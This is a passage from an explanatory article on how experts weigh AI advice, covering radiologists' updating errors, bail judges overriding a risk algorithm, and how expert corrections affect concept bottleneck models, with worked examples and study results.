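The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest radiologists, who saw both the X-ray and the clinical history. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (an area of the lung that looks denser than it should) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. On these, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Accuracy here means the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than one without it. The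 AI's AUC was 0.85, and the best statistical combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own assessment reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy.

The radiologists didn't achieve this gain. Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but on average their assessments came no closer to the reference standard. Seeing the clinical history brought them 4.0% closer to that standard. Some of that improvement may reflect agreement with a panel that had read the same notes, though the researchers found similar results with several other reference standards, including one based on the other participants' assessments.

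The average effect of AI advice was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Advice improved the radiologists' assessments when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and worsened them when the probability was in the middle of the range. It also worsened them when the radiologist was already confident that the finding was absent. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would not do worse on average in any of these groups, because they could give uninformative advice no weight. The radiologists must therefore have combined the advice with their own judgment incorrectly.

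### The two updating errors

Agarwal and colleagues fitted the weighted formula to the repeated readings. In the best-fitting version, radiologists gave their own odds a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26. A radiologist with these weights would put the patient in the earlier example at 35% instead of 57%. If the radiologist's own odds were 1:3, the AI's evidence would have to be about 41:1 to bring them to an even chance, compared with 3:1 under Bayes' rule.

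The researchers call this underweighting *automation neglect*. It alone can't explain why the advice made some assessments worse, because a radiologist who only underweights the AI still adjusts their assessment in the right direction, but by too little, as in the example.

The radiologists' other error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers call this *signal dependence neglect*. Models that assumed radiologists accounted for the overlap fitted the data much worse. The error makes people overconfident when the AI agrees with them, and it can also lead them to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction.

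Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist examines a patient's X-ray and puts the probability at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Among patients whose X-rays look that suspicious to a radiologist, an AI probability of only 30% may suggest that what the radiologist saw is harmless, in which case they should lower their estimate. But if they treat the prediction as separate evidence, they will raise their estimate because 30% is three times the usual rate. With the weights from the experiment, it would rise to about 59%.

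The radiologists showed this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing the prediction raised their average estimate, although correct updating would have lowered it. The table groups the repeated readings by the predicted effect of neglecting the overlap. Error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference standard, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predicted response to the AI | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
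|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by how often each occurs. This explains how the model's advice could leave its users' average performance unchanged even though the model was more accurate than most of them.

The evidence that radiologists underweight the AI is stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 0.26. In the model that allowed most fully for overlap, the AI's weight was 0.53, still only about half the weight radiologists gave their own evidence. These weights are averages, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with AI. The radiologists in the study also knew this tool mainly from its training materials. The hospital radiologists rejected fewer flagged clots in their second year, which suggests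 that weights can change with use, though not necessarily for the better.

*Calibration*, the match between a person's confidence and their accuracy, may help experts use AI advice. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists across 15 findings. Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, an increase of one standard deviation in calibration went with an extra gain from AI of about 0.5 percentage points, roughly as large as the average gain of 0.52 points. The link is plausible because someone who misjudges the strength of their own evidence can't know when to defer to the AI. But it was not statistically significant under another common measure of calibration, and it doesn't show that teaching radiologists to judge their own accuracy would make them better at using AI.

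### Judges who overrule an algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scored that risk from the defendant's age, criminal record and charges, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases, rejecting 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

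These overrides are hard to evaluate because researchers observe misconduct only among released defendants. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the algorithm was right. Judges also differ in strictness, and a strict judge may have a low misconduct rate just because they release few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore asked what misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge.

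They estimated the missing outcomes by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges within each shift. Among defendants whose risk scores fall below a given cutoff, each judge receives a comparable mix, so if one judge released all of them, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would estimate the rate for the whole group. If no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants they released, drew a line through the points and read off its value at 100% release. They repeated this for a range of cutoffs to match the judges' different release rates. They estimated a misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm recommended releasing.

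On average, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm would have produced at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

A judge can do worse than chance by detaining defendants who are less likely than average to commit misconduct. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point and the 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so the comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm.

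Some judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates. The researchers tested this by counting only violent offences, then only missed appearances, then all misconduct weighted by its cost to society. The results were similar, and 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm under the cost weighting. Different priorities therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

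### What the better judges knew

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. They had no more experience than the other judges, did not override the algorithm significantly more or less often, and used its inputs in much the same way. When the researchers modeled each group's decisions from those inputs, the predicted decisions led to similar misconduct rates, slightly higher than the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted ones, and the other judges' actual decisions led to more.

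This suggests that the groups differed in how they used *private information*, which the judge has and the algorithm does not. Judges usually decided before the hearing, so they got much of this information from a written report that also listed details the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges were less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were more likely than the better judges to release defendants whose reports noted aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct.

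Weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographics such as race.

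The evidence about what the better judges knew is weaker than the evidence that most judges did badly. The researchers counted a judge as better if the estimated probability that the judge underperformed the algorithm was below 90%, so the better group probably includes some who did underperform. Judges in this group were also more likely to require defendants to undergo supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If those conditions prevented misconduct, some of the judges' advantage came from changing defendants' behavior rather than predicting it.

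Judges can also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for instance, expect less blame for a release that an algorithm supported. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Judges who follow an algorithm more often have therefore not necessarily learned to use it well.

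### Results across many experiments

Like the radiologists and judges, people advised by a model often fail to beat it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The combinations tended to lose accuracy on decision tasks and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content.

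The meta-analysis also found that people and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising bad advice. The meta-analysis covers many tasks and kinds of participant, so its average is not an estimate for physicians checking a diagnostic tool's predictions.

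Radiology research can look more favourable to AI assistance because it often compares radiologists who use AI with radiologists who don't, rather than with the AI alone. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite meta-analytic evidence from such comparisons that AI assistance cuts reading time by 27% and raises sensitivity by 12% in relative terms.

### How one person can trust AI too much and too little

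Experts who underweight AI advice can still follow it when it is wrong, as physicians did in the experiments with planted errors. Suppose an AI presents 4:1 evidence of disease in two patients to a radiologist with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated. The radiologist puts the first patient's probability of disease at 45%, and the AI's evidence raises that estimate to 55%. If that patient is healthy, the radiologist has followed wrong advice. The radiologist puts the second patient's probability at 25%, and the same evidence raises it only to 35%. If that patient has the disease, the radiologist has rejected right advice.

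Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more would correct the second diagnosis but make errors like the first more common. To avoid both errors, the radiologist needs some evidence of which cases the AI gets right. The inexperienced mammogram readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues had almost no such evidence, so their rates of overreliance and underreliance were both high.

Differences in how researchers measure reliance add to the apparent conflict. Researchers who count how often people follow planted errors will record overreliance whenever wrong advice changes a close decision, even if the person gave the advice only a quarter of the weight it usually deserves. Agarwal and colleagues instead compared each response with what the evidence justified. A physician can therefore show automation bias on the first measure while still underusing the tool in general.

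### What an expert must know for an override to pay

When a decision has two options, overriding the AI raises expected accuracy only if the expert's additional evidence outweighs the AI's confidence in that case. The threshold is again *a* / (1 − *a*), but *a* is now the AI's chance of being right in this case, not its overall accuracy. Suppose an AI reads an opacity as pneumonia and is 80% likely to be right, so the odds are 4:1 in its favour. The radiologist then learns from the notes that the patient has never had a cough. If the absence of a cough is five times as likely without pneumonia as with it, the odds fall to 4:5 and the radiologist should override. If it is only twice as likely, the odds are still 2:1 in the AI's favour and the radiologist should not override.

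Only new evidence counts towards this threshold. A second look at the same shadow adds little if the AI's output already reflects it, even though it may feel like a strong reason to disagree. The clinical notes are better grounds because the AI never used them. The evidence must also predict the outcome. An out-of-state address did little to help the bail judges predict a defendant's risk, even though the algorithm had ignored it. Finally, the expert needs a reasonable idea of how strong the evidence is, since in the pneumonia example the difference between twice and five times as likely determines whether to override.

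A hospital can test whether its experts have such information by having them assess cases without the AI and then comparing cases for which the AI gave similar probabilities. If, among those cases, the experts' estimates are higher where the disease is present, they know something that the AI's output doesn't capture. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment passed this test across the AI's whole range of probabilities, but they combined their information with the AI's so poorly that, on average, the advice did not make them more accurate.

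## How an expert's correction overwrites a concept bottleneck model

The designers of a *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) decide in advance to treat every expert correction as certainly true, whereas the radiologists and judges in the last section chose for themselves how much weight to give a model's output.

A *concept* is a feature that a person can name and check, such as streaks or dots in a skin lesion. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first runs a set of concept detectors, *g*, on an image *x* to produce a list *ĉ* of probabilities, one for each concept. A label predictor, *f*, then uses the list to predict the label, for instance whether the lesion is a melanoma. The whole prediction is *ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The list is the bottleneck because *f* receives nothing else about the image.

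Suppose a model checks lesions for just two concepts and combines them into a score, using hypothetical weights:

score = −2 + 3 × streaks + 2 × dots

A logistic function turns the score into a probability of melanoma. A score of 0 becomes 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities. For one lesion, the detectors give 2% for streaks and 90% for dots. The score is −2 + 0.06 + 1.80 = −0.14, so the probability of melanoma is 47%.

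A dermatologist looks at the image, sees no dots and sets that value to 0. This lowers the score to −1.94 and the probability of melanoma to 13%. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a detector reports dots on unmarked skin and the user sets the value to 0.

This replacement is called an *intervention*. If the expert replaces the values of the concepts in a set *S*, the corrected list *c̃* contains the expert's values for those concepts and the detectors' values for all the others. The new prediction is *f*(*c̃*). Neither *g* nor *f* changes, so the model will make the same mistake on the next similar image.

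### Training the detectors and the label predictor

Developers need training images with labels for the concepts as well as for the diagnosis. They can then train the two parts in three ways:

- In *independent* training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from images, and *f* separately learns to predict the diagnosis from the true concept labels.
- In *sequential* training, *g* learns first, and *f* then learns from the probabilities that *g* produces.
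- In *joint* training, both learn at once by minimizing the error on the diagnosis plus *λ* times the error on the concepts. A small *λ* favours accurate diagnoses over accurate concepts.

The choice of training method affects how well the model responds to corrections. Suppose the dots detector rarely goes above 60%, even when a lesion clearly has dots. Under sequential or joint training, *f* can learn to treat 60% as strong evidence, and an expert who enters 100% may then push the score too far. Under independent training, *f* receives only true values, so a correct intervention resembles its training data. The disadvantage is that *f* has not been trained on the probabilities the detectors produce.

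### The first test of interventions

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older two-step design and tested what happens when someone corrects the concepts. One task was grading the severity of knee arthritis on X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other was identifying 200 bird species in photographs using 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

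Without corrections, the knee CBMs were about as accurate as an ordinary neural network. The bird CBMs got the species wrong in 20% to 24% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. On the knee X-rays, which were graded from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error, a measure of the typical distance between the predicted and recorded grade, from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also became much more accurate, but only after the researchers corrected several groups of concepts.

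The independently trained knee model was the most accurate when all ten concepts were correct, but slightly less accurate than the others when nobody corrected anything. One joint model, trained with a small *λ*, got slightly worse when it received the true concepts. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a similar effect on SkinCon, a dermatology dataset, where correcting concepts to their true values increased the error of sequential and joint models. They suspect the cause is *leakage*, meaning that a concept's numerical output carries information about the label beyond whether the concept is present. Correcting the concept erases that extra information.

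In the experiment by Koh and colleagues, the corrections came from the dataset's own labels rather than from a person, so the gains are an upper bound on what a real expert could be expected to achieve with the same concepts. The knee X-ray labels came mostly from a single radiologist, and the researchers took this as a hint that one radiologist working with a CBM might outperform either alone. But radiologists also use these concepts to assign the grade, so the recorded concepts may match the recorded grades more closely than a new radiologist's would.

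Koh and colleagues call their bird results optimistic, because the simulation assumes that experts never misidentify a concept and that all birds of a species look alike. The second assumption comes from their data cleaning, which gave every bird the concept values that most photographs of its species had. Shin and colleagues give the example of black terns, most of which have black underparts in the photographs, though some have white. A model trained on the cleaned labels may identify a black tern with white underparts correctly only if it wrongly predicts that the underparts are black. An expert who accurately changed the colour to white could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

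Later researchers often kept the assumption that corrections are true. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) states it explicitly, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still simulates interventions by copying in the true values. In the formula for reviewed accuracy, such simulations set the repair rate to 1 and the false override rate to 0 for every concept the expert checks. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption unrealistic. Real people made the corrections in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), and the corrected models were in most cases no more accurate than the uncorrected ones, and sometimes less accurate.

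### How a mistaken correction reaches the label

When the label predictor is linear, as in the lesion example, it is easy to calculate what a correction does. If *w_k* is the weight of concept *k*, overwriting that concept changes the score by:

*w_k* × (*c̃_k* − *ĉ_k*)

This expression does not include the concept's true value. When the dermatologist set dots to 0, the score changed by 2 × (0 − 0.90) = −1.80, whether or not the lesion had dots. If the lesion was a melanoma and the dermatologist had overlooked its dots, the mistake cut the estimated probability of melanoma from 47% to 13%.

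A correction changes the score most when the expert contradicts a confident detector. Confirming the dots would have moved the score by only 0.20. But if the detector's probabilities are well calibrated, its confident outputs are usually right, so the corrections that change the score most are also the most likely to be mistaken. With a nonlinear label predictor, the effect of a correction also depends on the other concepts, but *f* still receives no information about whether the correction is true.

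The chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of concepts. Suppose a model has ten concepts and each detector is right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the model gets all ten values right in 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). An expert who replaces every value and is right 90% of the time on each concept gets all ten right in 35% of cases (0.90¹⁰).

Telling the expert to change only the values they disagree with would not help, because if each value is either "present" or "absent", the final list still matches the expert's opinion on all ten concepts. If errors cluster in poor-quality images, both percentages would be higher, but the less accurate expert would still make the results worse.

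The effect of a wrong concept depends on the model. On the bird photographs, Shin and colleagues found that one wrong concept was associated with a 25% increase in the error on species. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) deliberately entered wrong values and found that a few of them only slightly reduced the accuracy of a model trained on clean labels. The results may differ because photographs on which a detector fails are often harder in other ways too, whereas Park and colleagues introduced errors into randomly chosen concepts.

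When Park and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the concept labels before training, the resulting models lost much more accuracy from the same kind of mistaken correction. True corrections helped these models a great deal, but from a lower start. A bird model trained on clean labels had 74.3% accuracy without any corrections and 99.8% with every concept corrected. A model trained with 40% of its concept labels flipped rose from 4.0% to only 53.1%. During training, *f* had learned the wrong links between concepts and species, which correcting the concepts could not repair.

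Errors could also spread between concepts. In an ordinary CBM, changing the value for dots does not affect the value for streaks, even if the two usually occur together. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes newer models that represent correlations between concepts, so that the expert has fewer concepts to correct. But if one correction updates several related values, a mistaken correction will alter them all.

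### Overwriting compared with weighing

An alternative to overwriting is to treat the expert's opinion as evidence and combine it with the detector's output by Bayes' rule. If the detector gives a concept the probability *p*, and an expert who is right with probability *q* says the concept is present, the new probability is:

*p* × *q* / [*p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)]

In the lesion example, the detector gives streaks a probability of 2%, or odds of 1:49. Suppose the dermatologist says that streaks are present and is right about streaks 80% of the time. The dermatologist is four times as likely to say this if there are streaks as if there are none, so the odds rise to 4:49, a probability of about 7.5%. An intervention sets the value to 100%, which Bayes' rule gives only if the expert is never wrong (*q* = 1).

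The table shows how each method affects the lesion's probability of melanoma when the same dermatologist reports streaks. The value for dots stays at 0.

| Detector's probability of streaks | Probability of streaks after weighing | Melanoma before the opinion | Melanoma after weighing | Melanoma after overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 13% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 31% | 15% | 25% | 73% |
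| 50% | 80% | 38% | 60% | 73% |
| 90% | 97% | 67% | 71% | 73% |

The two methods give nearly the same result when the detector already rates streaks as likely, and differ most when it gives them a very low probability. If that probability is 2%, the dermatologist would have to be more than 98% accurate for their report of streaks to make streaks more likely than not.

The calculation assumes that the detector's probabilities are calibrated and that the dermatologist is equally accurate whether streaks are present or absent, although many experts are better at ruling a feature in than ruling it out, or the reverse. It also assumes that the dermatologist's errors are unrelated to the detector's, both among lesions with streaks and among lesions without them. This last assumption is doubtful when both use the same image, as the radiologists and the AI did in the chest X-ray experiment.

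Weighing also requires an estimate of the expert's accuracy on each concept, which a hospital may not have. Overwriting doesn't, and the expert can easily predict its effect. Under weighing, a dermatologist who enters "streaks" and sees the melanoma estimate rise from 13% to 15% may reasonably wonder whether the correction registered. Overwriting also introduces less error when the expert is highly accurate. If this dermatologist were right 99.9% of the time, Bayes' rule would put the probability of streaks at 95%, close to the 100% that overwriting assigns.

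Some recent models reduce the effect of a correction but don't adjust for how reliable the expert is. *REC-CBM* (2026), a system for grading written answers, includes a statistical model of the errors in its concept predictions, which makes the grade less sensitive to any one concept and therefore to a teacher's edits. Correct edits still made the grades more accurate, and wrong or random ones made them less accurate. The design protects against unreliable concept detectors, but it treats a careful teacher's edit the same as a careless one's. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the main intervention adds an amount to the value of each concept that is present instead of replacing the value. Those concepts come from the dataset's labels, so the test assumes an expert who is always right. Pugnana and colleagues account for the expert's accuracy earlier, by training the model to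 decide when to ask the expert.

### When people express doubt

An expert who is unsure could enter a probability instead of "present" or "absent". Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, tested how CBMs and a related type of model respond to such answers. They first simulated uncertainty with UMNIST, a dataset they built. Each image blends handwritten digits, which are the concepts, and the task is to add them up. A setting from 0 to 1 controls how uncertain the concept labels are.

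Models trained only on labels that expressed full certainty benefited much less from corrections that expressed doubt, even when the doubt was slight. The same problem occurred on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where the models used 13 concepts to predict whether an X-ray had no abnormal finding. Training on uncertain labels restored much of the benefit, even when those labels and the later corrections differed in how uncertain they were. But too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

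Real doubt was harder to handle. The people who originally labelled the bird photographs marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The number Collins and colleagues chose to represent "probably" sometimes changed the models' accuracy dramatically. A single word also doesn't show which alternatives the person was considering. For example, someone may be unsure whether a beak is pointed or dagger-like but certain that it isn't round.

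The researchers asked 89 crowd workers to describe two birds each on 28 groups of concepts, such as beak shape, by selecting the answers they thought plausible and giving a probability for each. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains 4,984 responses. Most participants were reasonably well calibrated, though the many easy zeros for colours that hardly any bird has make calibration look better. A few were very poorly calibrated. On average, participants gave probabilities that were too low for unlikely features and too high for likely ones.

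When the researchers used these responses as interventions, some corrected a wrong species prediction and others made a correct prediction wrong. Training on uncertain labels reduced the harm but did not remove it. The participants were not bird experts, and about half of the photographs were ones the models usually got wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people's real doubt can cause these models to predict the wrong species, but not how often an expert's doubt would.

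An expert's entry overwrites the detector's value even when the expert is unsure. Suppose the dermatologist can't tell whether the lesion has streaks and enters 50%. This replaces the detector's 2%, so the score rises by 3 × 0.48 = 1.44 and the probability of melanoma goes from 13% to 38%. Under Bayes' rule, an opinion that is equally likely with or without streaks would leave the 2% unchanged. A model that accepts probabilities from experts therefore needs some way to combine them with its own, or at least a "don't know" button that keeps the detector's value.

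Marking a concept absent because it can't be seen is no safer. In the bird data, researchers commonly set a concept to zero when that part of the bird wasn't visible. Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs where the detectors had every concept right, so interventions should have changed nothing. Species error rose to more than seven times its original level. If a black tern's wing is out of sight, for example, setting "black wing" to zero replaces the detector's correct value with a wrong one.

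### Choosing which concepts to check

Checking 112 concepts on every photograph would take an expert far too long, so developers rank the concepts and ask about the most useful ones first. Of the rankings Shin and colleagues compared, the simplest starts with the concepts the detector is least certain about, those with probabilities closest to 50%. On the bird photographs, this ranking halved the error after 12 corrections, compared with 43 for concepts chosen at random. Sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of photographs, so that hard cases received more, also helped.

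Another ranking estimates how much the expert's answer would change the predicted label, weighting the effect of each possible answer, "present" or "absent", by the detector's probability for it. This ranking worked best on SkinCon, though it beat random choice by less than the best ranking did on the birds. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a ranking based on how concepts interact in separating the most likely labels. In one restaurant review, this ranking identified a wrongly detected concept, and correcting that concept alone fixed the predicted rating.

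Shin and colleagues always supplied the true value, and they accounted for the expert's time but not the expert's mistakes. Suppose a calibrated detector gives each lesion in a group a 2% probability of having streaks. An infallible expert would report streaks in 2% of them. An expert who is right 80% of the time would report streaks in 21%, and more than nine in ten of those reports would be false. A ranking calculated as if every answer were true can therefore rest on a badly wrong estimate of what a real expert is likely to say.

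Starting with uncertain concepts gives some protection against mistaken corrections, because the expert is less likely to overwrite values that are probably already right. If the detector gives a concept a probability of 50%, an expert who is right 80% of the time improves on it even by overwriting it. This works only if the expert remains accurate on the concepts where the detector is uncertain, which may not be the case if, for example, the image is blurred.

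In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) try to separate concepts that confuse the model from concepts on which people disagree. They report that, on a set of restaurant reviews, true corrections raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points when applied to the disputed concepts and by 6.4 points when applied to the concepts that confused the model. They conclude that developers with a limited budget should correct the disputed concepts first.

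These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers describe replacing the top five concepts but list only four for this dataset. The advice also depends heavily on the corrections being accurate. Annotators had marked about half of the concept labels "unknown", including 76% of those for restaurant noise level. An ideal expert could resolve these labels, but a real one has only the same ambiguous review to work from. The concepts with the largest simulated gains may therefore be the ones that real experts most often get wrong.

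*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) proposes ranking concepts to ask about by combining the detector's uncertainty, the concept's importance for the label, and confidence that the supervisor will correct the concept accurately. A dermatologist who is good at spotting dots but poor at spotting streaks could then be asked mainly about dots.

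## What mistaken and partial corrections do to accuracy

Researchers can measure what an expert's mistakes do to a CBM only if they know the true value of every concept and the exact rule that links the concepts to the label. Real datasets rarely provide both. For *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues therefore built an artificial task in which models sort drawings of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents.

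A robot's type depends on its score. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 points each, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 points and elbows subtract 2, and every robot loses another 16.5. Robots with a positive score are nearly always Glorps, and those with a negative score are nearly always Drents. Most exceptions are among the 8% of robots with scores closest to zero, whose type matches their score only 89% of the time.

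The standard CBM has seven concepts, one for each of these features except elbows. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and the knee detector does no better than random guessing.

The researchers took corrections from three sources: one that always gave the true value, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on each concept, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which looked at a larger version of the image. Each could correct up to one, up to three or all of a robot's concepts. The software requested corrections only when they had more than a 20% chance of changing a robot's predicted type, and it picked the concepts most likely to change it. Judging by the published figures, it requested corrections for about three robots in ten.

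| Source of corrections | None | Up to one concept | Up to three concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert, 80% accurate | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

### Why more corrections from a fallible expert did worse

One answer from the expert raised the CBM's accuracy by about four points, but further answers reversed more than half of that gain. An ordinary, uncorrected neural network scored 88%, so the CBM was slightly more accurate than that after one answer and less accurate after all seven.

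Knees explain most of the pattern. For about 31% of robots, the other features nearly balance, so the predicted type depends on whether the model detects knees. The knee detector is right 50% of the time, so an expert who is right 80% of the time improves on it. But the other detectors seem to be right almost always, so the expert's answers make those values less accurate. If only the knee detector makes mistakes, a robot has on average 0.5 wrong values before correction, 0.2 after the expert answers about knees, 0.6 after two more answers, and 1.4 after all seven.

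Accuracies calculated from the published scoring rule alone come close to the measured ones, though these calculations are not the researchers' own. Suppose again that only the knee detector makes mistakes, and that the software consults the expert only on those 31% of robots. Before correction, the model gets half of these robots and nearly all of the others right, which gives an overall accuracy of 84%. With the true answer about knees, it reaches 93%, and the remaining errors come mainly from the missing information about elbows. With the 80% expert, it reaches about 90% if the expert answers only about knees and 87% if the expert answers about everything.

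A developer who lets experts correct everything therefore needs to know that they are more accurate than the detector on every concept.

### Two correctors with the same average accuracy

The language model also answered about 80% of the concepts correctly, but its corrections were far less useful. Across this list of concepts and a less complete one, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's achieved 11%. On the seven concepts in the table, the language model's corrections slightly lowered accuracy.

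Its errors were concentrated on knees, where it was right only half the time. To average about 80% overall, it must have been right about 85% of the time on the other concepts, better than the expert, but those concepts rarely needed correcting.

The researchers confirmed this by swapping only the two sets of answers about knees. At the limit of one concept, the language model's corrections brought accuracy to 88.5% with the expert's knee answers, while the expert's corrections brought it to only 84.0% with the language model's. Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points. A hospital that knows only its dermatologists' average accuracy therefore can't predict whether their corrections will help. It would have to test them on the features its detectors get wrong.

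The comparison also shows a weakness of simulated experts. The researchers applied their chosen figure of 80% to every concept, but a person would probably do worst on features that are hard to see, where detectors also tend to fail. In that respect, the language model may resemble a real reviewer more than the simulated expert does. The simulated expert also answers every question without being influenced by the value already on the screen, whereas real reviewers can skip a question, stop early or defer to the model. The researchers warn that their accuracies may be higher than real data would allow.

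### A constraint that removes the gain from correction

Developers sometimes restrict the weights of a label predictor to match expert knowledge, for example by ensuring that streaks can never lower the estimated probability of melanoma. Skirzyński and colleagues tested a mistaken restriction by requiring the weight on knees to be zero or positive, although its true value is negative. Training then set the weight to zero. A developer could plausibly make this mistake, because both types of robot can have knees and the detector can't recognise them. Developers would probably not notice it in a standard accuracy check, since training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%.

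Before any corrections, the restricted model was more accurate than the unrestricted one because it ignored a detector that was no better than chance. But correcting every concept raised the restricted model's accuracy by only one or two points and the unrestricted model's by about eight, so the unrestricted model ended up more accurate.

With a fallible expert, restricting the model might be the better choice. Under the published rule, a model that ignores knees can get about 91% of robots right, and the small gain from correction suggests that the restricted model scored around 90% without it. The unrestricted model reached at most 88.6% with the 80% expert.

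### Errors that cancel each other

Even an infallible expert can make a prediction worse by stopping too early. Suppose a model adds 2 to its score if it detects one concept, subtracts 2 if it detects another, and starts from 1. A positive score means disease. The patient has neither feature, but the detectors report both:

score = 1 + 2 − 2 = 1

The true score is also 1, so the two errors cancel and the prediction is the same as if the detectors had been right. If an expert correctly removes the first false detection but leaves the second, the score falls to −1 and the prediction wrongly changes to no disease. Removing the second as well returns the score to 1 and the prediction to disease.

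Training can cause such errors to cancel. If two detectors often make mistakes together, a label predictor trained on their outputs can learn weights that compensate. When an expert corrects only one of the two outputs, those weights no longer compensate properly for the remaining error.

In some designs, stopping early lowers accuracy for a different reason. An energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM) learns to predict the label both from the image and from the concepts. In the robot experiment, it used the image until someone made a correction and the concepts from then on. It scored 87.3% with no corrections, 85.0% after up to one true correction, 85.4% after up to three, and 91.0% after all of them. Accuracy fell at first because the first correction switched the model to a list of concepts that still contained most of the detectors' errors. With the 80% expert, accuracy fell to 81.4%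 after up to three corrections and recovered only to 85.4% after all of them, so the model was most accurate with no corrections.

### Leakage

Shin and colleagues suspected leakage when true corrections made their dermatology models worse. Skirzyński and colleagues tested for it by rounding a model's concept outputs to "present" or "absent". If the detector gave 60% for a concept, for instance, they entered 100%. Rounding changes no answer, so a model that uses only the answers should lose no accuracy.

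Suppose all the robots have a metallic surface, and the detector for "metallic" gives 90% for Glorps and 60% for Drents. A label predictor can separate the two types perfectly by labeling anything above 75% a Glorp. Rounding turns both outputs into 100%, so the model labels every robot a Glorp. An expert who correctly confirms that a Drent is metallic also raises its output to 100%, and the model then mislabels it as a Glorp.

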